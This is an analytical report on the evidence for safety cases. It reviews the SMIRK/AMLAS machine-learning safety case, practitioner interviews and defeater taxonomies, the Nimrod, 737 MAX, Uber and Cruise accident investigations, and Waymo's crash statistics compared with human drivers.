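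The project's industrial partners were also so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which Borg and colleagues acknowledge weakens their work. A later engineer who doubts the 10-metre limit can read why the team chose it, but may not be able to find the person who made the judgement. Companies with a product on the market have more to lose, so published safety cases may continue to come mainly from simulators and research projects.

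In all three reports, the reasoning is weakest on how well the component must perform. The SMIRK team borrowed its limits, the runway requirements contain no accuracy figure, and the SimLingo paper doesn't discuss a required success rate. Paterson and colleagues list precise measures for safety requirements among the open questions for AMLAS. A team can describe its data and design decisions from its own work, but to set a limit it has to know how much harm people will accept, which it can't learn from the network.

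SMIRK's completed safety case shows that a team outside York can follow AMLAS from beginning to end, connect a hazard to a test result and publish the whole record. But AMLAS requires teams to justify each limit without specifying what the limit should be, so a team can produce every document for a component that is not safe. SMIRK's safety case had all 34 documents, yet the number of sequences in which the component repeatedly missed pedestrians was more than twice what its own requirement allowed.

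## Surveys, interviews and document reviews

A case report covers one team and one system, whereas people who write or assess safety cases for a living have seen many safety cases. Several researchers have asked them what they gain from the work and what obstacles they face.

### Seven claimed benefits

NASA paid for one of the broadest attempts to find out whether safety cases achieve anything. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. They already knew the field well, having described twelve uses of assurance cases in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015). They extracted seven claims:

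- Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
- They organize information more effectively than conventional methods.
- They meet modern certification challenges.
- They offer an efficient path to certification compared with other approaches.
- They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

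The claim that assurance cases succeed where suitable is hard to refute, because anyone can call a failed project unsuitable. Practitioners can speak with more authority about how well a safety case organizes information. For example, someone who has searched for the reason behind a failover setting in both a folder of test reports and a structured argument knows which search took longer. To find out whether safety cases are more comprehensive, researchers would need a comparison, such as having two teams analyse the same aircraft and counting the hazards each missed.

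None of the seven claims is that assurance cases prevent accidents, which are so rare that practitioners could hardly know.

### What practitioners value and what hinders them

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 39 practitioners and six academic researchers to an interview, and nine accepted. The nine were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal agency and two university researchers. They had six to 25 years of experience, in fields that included cars, railways, medical devices and aviation. After interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, Cheng and colleagues asked them to rate the importance of each benefit and difficulty from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

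| Benefit | People who mentioned it | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Helps developers and assessors communicate | 7 | 3.86 |
| Gives the team a framework for thinking about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| Supports new kinds of system that have no rules yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Is easy to understand as a diagram | 4 | 3.14 |

These averages fit seven sets of answers (27/7, 26/7 and 22/7) but not nine, so two participants apparently skipped the survey. If so, a one-point increase in one person's rating would close the gap between 3.71 and 3.86. The ratings measure how important a benefit is, so a participant could rate communication highly even if the safety cases at their workplace were a poor means of communication.

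The interviews are more informative than the scores. One safety analyst said that writing an argument down exposes an assumption and prompts the question "do we have evidence that it is true?"

All seven difficulties had average ratings above 3. Participants considered the most important to be that large safety cases are hard to navigate and understand, especially as diagrams. The diagrams that people found easy to understand therefore seem to lose this advantage as they grow. One analyst used GSN only in small amounts, surrounded by text and tables. The second most important difficulty was keeping the safety case up to date when the software changes. The third was the special skill needed to write a convincing argument, which is hard to acquire because companies seldom share real examples. Some participants also worried that manufacturers have enough freedom in building their arguments to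 leave out aspects of safety.

Seven of the nine advised starting the safety case early and updating it often. Cheng and colleagues note that this advice recurs in the literature and that few teams follow it.

The sample probably over-represents people who favour safety cases. Cheng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and safety conferences, and four out of five people they invited did not take part. People who think safety cases are a waste of time had little reason to spend an hour discussing them.

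Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, nine of whom had experience with cars or autonomous vehicles, about how they decide whether to believe the claims in a safety case. They described reviews and searches for defeaters, as well as obstacles including extra work, poor guidance and safety culture. Interviewees in both studies, six years apart, described a shortage of know-how, which makes that finding more credible. But both concern safety cases in general, so they provide little evidence about how engineers justify their choice of training images for a neural network.

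### Why favourable opinions are weak evidence

Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins work at the University of York, where GSN and AMLAS originated, so they are unlikely to be hostile to safety cases. But in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* they call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They point out that the 2017 NASA results rest entirely on a literature review and interviewees' self-reports, and that the literature contains very little systematic research. They regard accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

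Their main concern is whether the money and effort would do more for safety elsewhere. An engineer who spends a month writing justifications for the taxiing aircraft could spend it testing the failover on worn runway markings. Some critics would prefer detailed rules for each industry, with checks that developers follow them.

Favourable interviews cannot show whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues observe that, in the worst case, producing a safety case at least gives engineers the impression that it is valuable. Interviewers would then hear the same praise whether or not it had prevented accidents. Interviews are better evidence of needs and obstacles, because engineers can describe these from direct experience, such as when updating a diagram took a week.

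However, the lack of evidence does not show that safety cases fail. Evidence is hard to collect because few real safety cases are public, companies often cannot share their data, and managers are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. Most other safety activities also lack evidence. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" means. Replacing safety cases with such standards would therefore mean relying on another poorly tested method.

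### Studying how safety cases change behaviour

Most claims about safety cases connect a method to a result and omit the steps between them. Graydon (2020) derived more testable versions in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, which state that one form of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative would. Habli and colleagues object that these versions leave out the type of system and the circumstances in which people build it. They want researchers to develop *process theories*, which explain how safety cases affect what people do, and to test rival theories against each other, including some that are quite negative about safety cases.

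For the taxiing aircraft, a favourable theory might be that an engineer who has to justify dividing the failover into two stages realizes that the network could switch itself back on. The designers would then add a lock to prevent this, removing one way the aircraft could leave the runway. A rival theory is that the team writes the safety case after finishing the design, the assessor approves it, and nobody changes anything. Researchers could compare these theories by checking the project's records for design changes that began with a question about the argument. They might also find, as Habli and colleagues suggest, that designers listen only when they respect the people who write the safety case.

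Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents produced under DO-178C. It would cover wheel-braking software in a piloted airliner and autonomous taxiing software in an unmanned aircraft. The second system is very like the taxiing aircraft. One plausible hypothesis is that a clearer, more rigorous argument has very little effect on safety events caused by the braking software but reduces those caused by the taxiing software. They add that too much rigour, such as formal mathematical notation, could make matters worse by complicating communication and hiding doubts that are hard to formalize.

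The proposed long-term measure is the number of software-induced safety events over five years. Overruns alone would be too rare to show an improvement. A hundred aircraft each making ten taxi runs a day would complete about 1.8 million runs in that time, with about two overruns at the illustrative target rate of one per million. If a better safety case halved that rate, the drop from two overruns to one would be too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need to count more frequent events or use the study's intermediate measure, which is how well engineers understand and control the ways the software could contribute to a hazard.

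Such a study would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would fund it. They think observing one method closely in a real company is more feasible. Observation might also change what researchers regard as a problem. Manual work on safety cases may be what helps engineers understand their system better, though many researchers treat it as a weakness to automate away.

### The cost of keeping reasons current

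When an engineer records why a failover waits half a second, the person who benefits may be someone who joins the project five years later. Busy engineers therefore have a reason to put off writing the record, even if they think it is worthwhile. The record also has to be updated every time the system changes.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a company whose industrial control system has evolved since the 1980s and now has more than a million lines of code. Hundreds of engineers around the world work on the system, and they must analyse every change to the source code before making it. They record on a form whether the reported problem is safety critical, how the change affects general system functions and which library items it affects. These analyses are a crucial part of the safety case that the company presents to an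 external assessor.

A form like this works best when a change stays in one part of the program. Retraining the taxiing aircraft's network can change all of its two million parameters, so an assessor would learn almost nothing from a list of the affected parts. A more useful form would record which of the old test results still apply and why.

According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), developers traditionally maintain safety cases by hand. They decide whether the evidence still supports its claims, check whether the argument reflects any new safety requirements, and review its logic. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) still described the process in industry as manual, error-prone and expensive. Safety standards recommend keeping the safety case up to date but give no specific guidelines for doing so.

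Cârlan and colleagues reviewed proposed partly automated methods and found that they mark more of a safety case as affected by a change than really is. Suppose the operator lets the taxiing aircraft's network stay engaged longer before failover. This threatens the claim that the failover disengages the network in time, but not the claim that it notices unfit estimates. Both claims rely on the same log of 32 tests, so a method that follows every link from the log would flag both. In a large safety case, engineers could spend days dismissing false warnings and begin to dismiss real ones too. The methods also do little to measure the size of an effect and give guidance for only a few kinds of change.

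Cârlan and colleagues found this tendency to flag too much in methods from the research literature. They give the state of industry as their reason for reviewing that literature. In 2025, Abeywickrama and colleagues nevertheless cited the review as identifying shortcomings in current safety case practices, including overly pessimistic analyses of change. Someone who read both papers could easily think that two teams had independently studied what companies do.

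### Doubts found in published safety cases

Documents are a useful check on interviews because they do not depend on what people remember. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Knight, Greenwell and Holloway (2005) looked for fallacies in three industrial safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. They searched for papers published from 2004 to 2024 and obtained six safety arguments from ten papers, including some that their own team had written for drones. Two of the researchers analysed the defeaters independently, and the team settled on seven categories. The drone examples below are theirs, and the taxiing examples apply the same ideas.

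| Category | Doubt about a drone | Similar doubt about the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The argument treats a battery as healthy because it has had no fault before | The argument treats the network as accurate because the aircraft has never left the runway |
| Context | Interference stops the battery reading from reaching the ground station | A mechanic has mounted the camera at the wrong angle |
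| Validity of evidence | The training data omit wind patterns around tall buildings | The training pictures omit aircraft that enter halfway along the runway |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system | Nobody specified how accurate the position estimate must be |
| Structure | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup | The network and its monitor share a camera |
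| Adversary | Someone jams the communications | Someone paints a false centerline |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence defeats obstacle avoidance | A gust pushes the aircraft sideways during failover |

Rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters differ in what they attack. Gohar and colleagues mostly sort doubts by where they come from, which is more helpful to a reviewer who doesn't know where to start looking. They acknowledge that their categories overlap. Faulty sensor data, for example, could count as a problem of context, evidence or uncertainty.

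The taxonomy shows what kinds of doubt people have recorded, but not how common each kind is. Gohar and colleagues often found papers with partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters, and excluded them. The taxonomy therefore includes nothing from safety cases whose writers never questioned them, which may be the most dangerous kind. They have applied the taxonomy to their own safety case for a drone flight authorization system, but have not yet tested whether it helps other reviewers find more flaws. They warn that reviewers who keep to the categories may overlook new kinds of doubt.

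A checklist can also lead reviewers to reject good evidence. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. But the gambler's fallacy is the belief that independent chance events influence each other, as when someone expects tails because a coin has just landed heads five times. If the 100 flights were independent and representative of normal use, they show at 95 percent confidence that the drone fails in fewer than about 3 percent of flights. That is sound evidence of a limit on the failure rate, though far too weak to show that the drone is safe.

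## Accident investigations

Accident investigators see documents that companies normally keep private, and they can compare what engineers believed with what happened. Two of the four accidents below involved conventional aircraft and two involved self-driving cars.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot air duct. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the pipes reached 400 degrees, and that the crew could not get to that part of the fuselage, which had no automatic fire suppression.

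BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* dates the work from April 2001 to March 2005 and puts its cost at over £400,000. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the safety case's failure to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

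Thirty years of flying provides evidence, but much of it came from Nimrods with different equipment. The manufacturers fitted the first hot duct in about 1969, extended the hot air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The air force also began using the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. The early decades therefore gave little evidence about the danger of refuelling an ageing Nimrod in flight.

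The engineers had listed the fire hazard as H73 in their hazard log. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company's staff gave the impression that they had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team then rated H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team leader later gave evidence that they had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

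Other people could have noticed the danger. Ground crews at the Nimrod's home base knew the aircraft best, but they had no part in the safety case and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". Managers also did not monitor trends in fuel leaks, according to a chapter of the review on the website of UKMAMS OBA, a military veterans' association.

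Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly, and apologised.

### The pilots Boeing expected

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors.

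In October 2018 a faulty reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 the same kind of fault led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's hazard assessment classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A major failure may reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Boeing's rating depended on several assumptions about pilots:

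- They would readily recognize the unwanted movement.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength to counter it.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedure they had memorized for such failures.

These assumptions were in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that the guidance expected a response within three seconds.

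Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. Its engineers made the tail move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one the simulator pilots faced. It would be an equivalent mistake to test how an observer brakes the taxiing aircraft by switching off the network on a clear day, because in fog the observer would also have trouble seeing the centerline and might have other alarms to deal with.

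In terms of a risk model, the pilots were a barrier. On the scale commonly used in aviation, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. If MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 hours, pilots could fail to recover in at most one activation out of 10,000:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

At that rate, two crashes would be expected only after about 20,000 wrong activations. Assuming that pilots are this reliable would require strong evidence, which a simulator test without the alerts could not provide.

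Boeing had an opportunity to reconsider the hazard in 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, but its pilots evaluated it again in a simulator and the rating stayed the same. Lion Air's staff had a later opportunity, after another crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The captain reported several alerts to an engineer, but according to the investigators the log did not mention the continuous shaking of the control column or the procedure the crew had used. The next crew therefore did not have this information.

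Indonesian investigators told the families of the Lion Air JT610 victims that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong (The Jakarta Post, *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, 2019). The NTSB (2019) told the FAA that the guidance itself was inadequate. A reviewer who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidance would have missed the error.

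### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes an organisation with little recorded safety reasoning. The group had no formal safety plan, safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety management but lacked experience in it.

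The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The software also assumed a likely goal for some road users, for example that a vehicle would follow its lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could not predict that such pedestrians would cross unless it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

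Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians outside crossings, and their training included motorized dummies that stepped into the road. The company had prepared them for a hazard that its software was poorly equipped to handle. Its cars had travelled the test route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, even 50,000 independent runs without a death would show only that fatal crashes happened less than once in about 17,000 runs.

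The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was going 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

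Removing only the one-second delay would have helped little. When the software recognized the danger, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking immediately within those limits, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 35 miles per hour. Police found that the car could decelerate at 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had reached that rate instantly, it would have stopped in about 21 metres. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

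The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled during automated driving because the system's radar might interfere with Uber's. In a British test that recreated the crash, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Uber later solved the interference by changing its radar frequency. Uber therefore had a genuine reason to disable the system, but that reason did not justify leaving the car without an equivalent.

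That left the operator, who spent nearly a third of the trip looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had at least 1.9 seconds after leaving a curve to begin braking, and could have stopped in time. But the operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and research consistently finds that people monitor automation badly, especially when it rarely fails.

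About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. From April 2017 to February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber could not document how often it had checked, so nobody could tell what share of the operators checked had broken it. A safety indicator needs the number of checks as well as the number of violations. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in automated mode, most of them minor.

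The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips, so the operator's failure should not have been ranked first. The NTSB's findings partly support this objection. Anyone who relies on a person as the last barrier has to show that people can stay attentive in that role, and Uber had evidence that some of its operators were not doing so.

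### What Cruise's car did next

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate what the car did. Their findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, show how a protective measure became a hazard. The software wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. It was designed to leave the traffic lane after such an impact, which is sensible if another car has scraped the door. The software was no longer tracking the woman, although her legs were visible to a side camera. Exponent concluded that an attentive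 human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The unsafe assumption was that the software had correctly identified the kind of collision. When a pedestrian disappears from view just before an impact, the car should stay where it is until someone has checked underneath. Engineers could have found this problem by asking what would happen if the car pulled over after each kind of collision, including one the software had misidentified. Similarly, the taxiing aircraft might be designed to clear the runway after a fault, which would be dangerous if the fault was a collision with a ground worker.

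Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account. Employees who met officials the next day knew that the car had dragged the woman, but did not say so. They planned to play the video and let officials see for themselves, but connection problems interfered with playback in some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety agency also omitted the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

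Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, so the later admission deserves more weight. The omission also mattered for safety, because officials who knew only about the first impact would have had no reason to question the manoeuvre that followed.

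### Missing, wrong and ignored reasons

Safety reasoning can fail because nobody recorded or passed on a reason, because the recorded reason was wrong, or because people ignored information they already had. All four accidents involved more than one of these failures:

| Accident | Missing | Wrong | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Why the bay needed no fire suppression | A fire was improbable, so the risk was tolerable | H73 was still open; a duct had ruptured in 2004 |
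| 737 MAX | How the previous crew had regained control | Pilots would respond promptly and correctly | No clear case before the first crash |
| Uber | A safety plan; why one operator was enough | The operator would stay attentive | People crossed away from crossings; operators used phones |
| Cruise | The dragging, in its account to regulators | Pulling over was safe after the collision the software had inferred | Employees knew about the dragging |

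Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Engineers can find a missing reason by requiring one for every barrier they add or remove. If Uber had used a template with a field for why the Volvo's braking could be switched off, someone there would at least have had to write an answer.

A template would not have helped Boeing, because Boeing would have filled it in with its wrong assumption. Finding that kind of error takes a test that could prove the assumption false, such as putting pilots in a simulator that reproduces the sensor fault and all the alerts it triggers. Someone has to choose that test deliberately, since a simpler one may be cheaper and more likely to give the expected result.

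More documentation helps even less when people ignore information they already have. The Nimrod's hazard log already listed H73, and the ministry's team and QinetiQ could have seen that it was open by reading BAE Systems' reports. Someone has to be responsible for reading the log and have the authority to ground the aircraft. Software could help by not showing the claim "all hazards are under control" as supported while any entry is open.

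These categories overlap. H73 had no proper assessment at first, then a wrong one, and people ignored signs of the problem throughout. Uber's gradual removal of protections also resembles practical drift, because each change had an operational or technical reason and no death had yet shown the increased risk.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks that failures like the Nimrod's happen because safety cases ask people to argue that a system is safe, which invites confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that this criticism goes beyond cost, since it suggests that safety cases could do harm even if they were free. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork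 Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it, and gives the Nimrod as an example.

Haddon-Cave agreed with much of this. His review listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases. One was that they set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be. Outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, produced huge documents, and auditors checked the process but not the substance. In 2017 he said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

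Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, had already heard similar complaints during his inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. One witness told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. Cullen's reports began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* similarly cites the finding that a careful safety case would have saved the Nimrod in support of the method. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because almost any method works if people apply it carefully enough. Leveson criticises what ordinary engineers do under commercial pressure when their task is to reach a favourable conclusion. Habli and colleagues find some of the criticisms easy to reject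 but accept that others are plausible.

The other accidents provide a better defence of safety cases. Boeing's engineers made their mistake in a hazard assessment, where they were supposed to look for danger, yet they tested their assumption about pilots in a way that was likely to confirm it. Uber had no formal safety plan, and its cars were no safer without one. In Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, engineers closely examine what operators believe when they act, so it might have exposed Boeing's assumption. But engineers would still be prone to confirmation bias without safety cases, and the written arguments in a safety case can make an assumption easier for outsiders to challenge.

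Haddon-Cave proposed keeping the method but changing how people use it. He recommended that the ministry rename safety cases "risk cases" and write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The review also drew on advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed.

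Involving operators is probably the most useful of these reforms, because it brings in people who know what happens in practice, such as Nimrod mechanics who deal with fuel leaks or Uber operators who meet pedestrians outside crossings. Renaming the document a risk case seems less useful. Haddon-Cave defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so its writers would still be looking for confirmation. Writing it in-house also has a drawback, since the people who know a system best may be under pressure to keep it in use. Boeing, for example, knew the 737 MAX well but still needed an independent reviewer to question its assumption about pilots.

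In a *Nimrod Review* statement (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, draws on the review in its chapter on common pitfalls. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors includes the shortcomings and traps that the review identified. The lessons reached official guidance, but these documents do not show whether safety cases improved.

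### Hindsight and the missing comparison

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that people should have seen it coming. A reader of the Nimrod Review already knows that H73 was the hazard that led to the fire. If the log had held 100 hazards, an engineer in 2004 would have seen 40 open entries with no sign of which one would lead to a fire. This makes it harder to judge whether a better process would have picked out H73 in time, but it doesn't excuse the engineers, because 40 open entries would have been reason enough not to sign.

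Investigators can reduce the bias by reconstructing what people knew at each moment. The NTSB did this in Tempe when it took into account that even an attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian while the car was still in the curve. Investigators should also ask what other warnings people had at the time, including those that turned out to be harmless.

Accident reports also lack a comparison group. Suppose 80 percent of aircraft lost to technical faults had safety cases that nobody had read properly. If the same was true of 80 percent of all aircraft, an unread safety case would tell us nothing about which ones were likely to crash. If it was true of only 20 percent, aircraft with unread safety cases would be 16 times as likely to be lost:

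(0.8/0.2) / (0.2/0.8) = 16

Accident reports alone cannot supply the second percentage, which is a serious problem given Haddon-Cave's own findings. If the twelve shortcomings were common in military safety cases, many aircraft with poor safety cases did not crash. The shortcomings could still have been a cause of the Nimrod's loss, but they don't explain why this aircraft crashed and the others did not.

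Accident evidence sometimes allows a small comparison. The Lion Air aircraft flew twice with the same fault and different crews, and only the second flight crashed. The first flight shows that recovery was possible, but its crew turned the electric trim back on once before leaving it off, so their success gives little support to the assumption that pilots will respond promptly and correctly.

Claims about what would have prevented an accident also differ in strength. After the Tempe crash, testers could put a standard Volvo on a track, send a dummy with a bicycle across its path and measure what happened. Haddon-Cave concluded that more careful engineers would have found and removed the Nimrod's fire hazard. This is plausible because the hazard was already in the log, but it is a judgement about what people would have done, and nobody can rerun the four years of work to test it.

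## Observation of vehicles in service

Operating records cover the uneventful miles that accident reports leave out. The self-taxiing aircraft has made too few runs to provide such records. The largest public ones come from driverless cars, especially those of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### What the companies claimed beforehand

Waymo outlines its safety case on the web page where it publishes its crash data. Its top-level goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Engineers divide the hazards along several dimensions, set acceptance criteria, and assess the claims and evidence before the cars drive without a human driver. They test every new version against criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operations that support it. They judge how well the car avoids collisions by comparing it with a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired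 and watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, published an outline in 2021. The outline's top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it are that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving, and cope with misuse and unavoidable events, and that the organisation developing them is trustworthy.

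Neither outline lets an outsider check the reasoning. Waymo's description names acceptance criteria and kinds of evidence, but doesn't give the criteria's values or the results. The equivalent for the taxiing aircraft would be publishing the claim that perception failover is reliable, but not the required 75 percent or the 32 tests. Waymo does report that an independent auditor found its remote assistance programme, in which people elsewhere respond when a car's software requests help interpreting a scene, in line with industry best practice. The public can compare the safety case's conclusion with crash data, but can't examine most of the reasons for that conclusion.

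### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. The table compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts are derived from Waymo's published figures. The 95 percent intervals use the usual calculation for rare events and treat the human rate as exactly known.

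| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85) |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 93% (84–97) |

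These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the reduction varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The totals include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front, or whether it had braked unexpectedly.

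Waymo's own researchers made this comparison, using the method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied to 56.7 million miles of driving in a peer-reviewed journal paper. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

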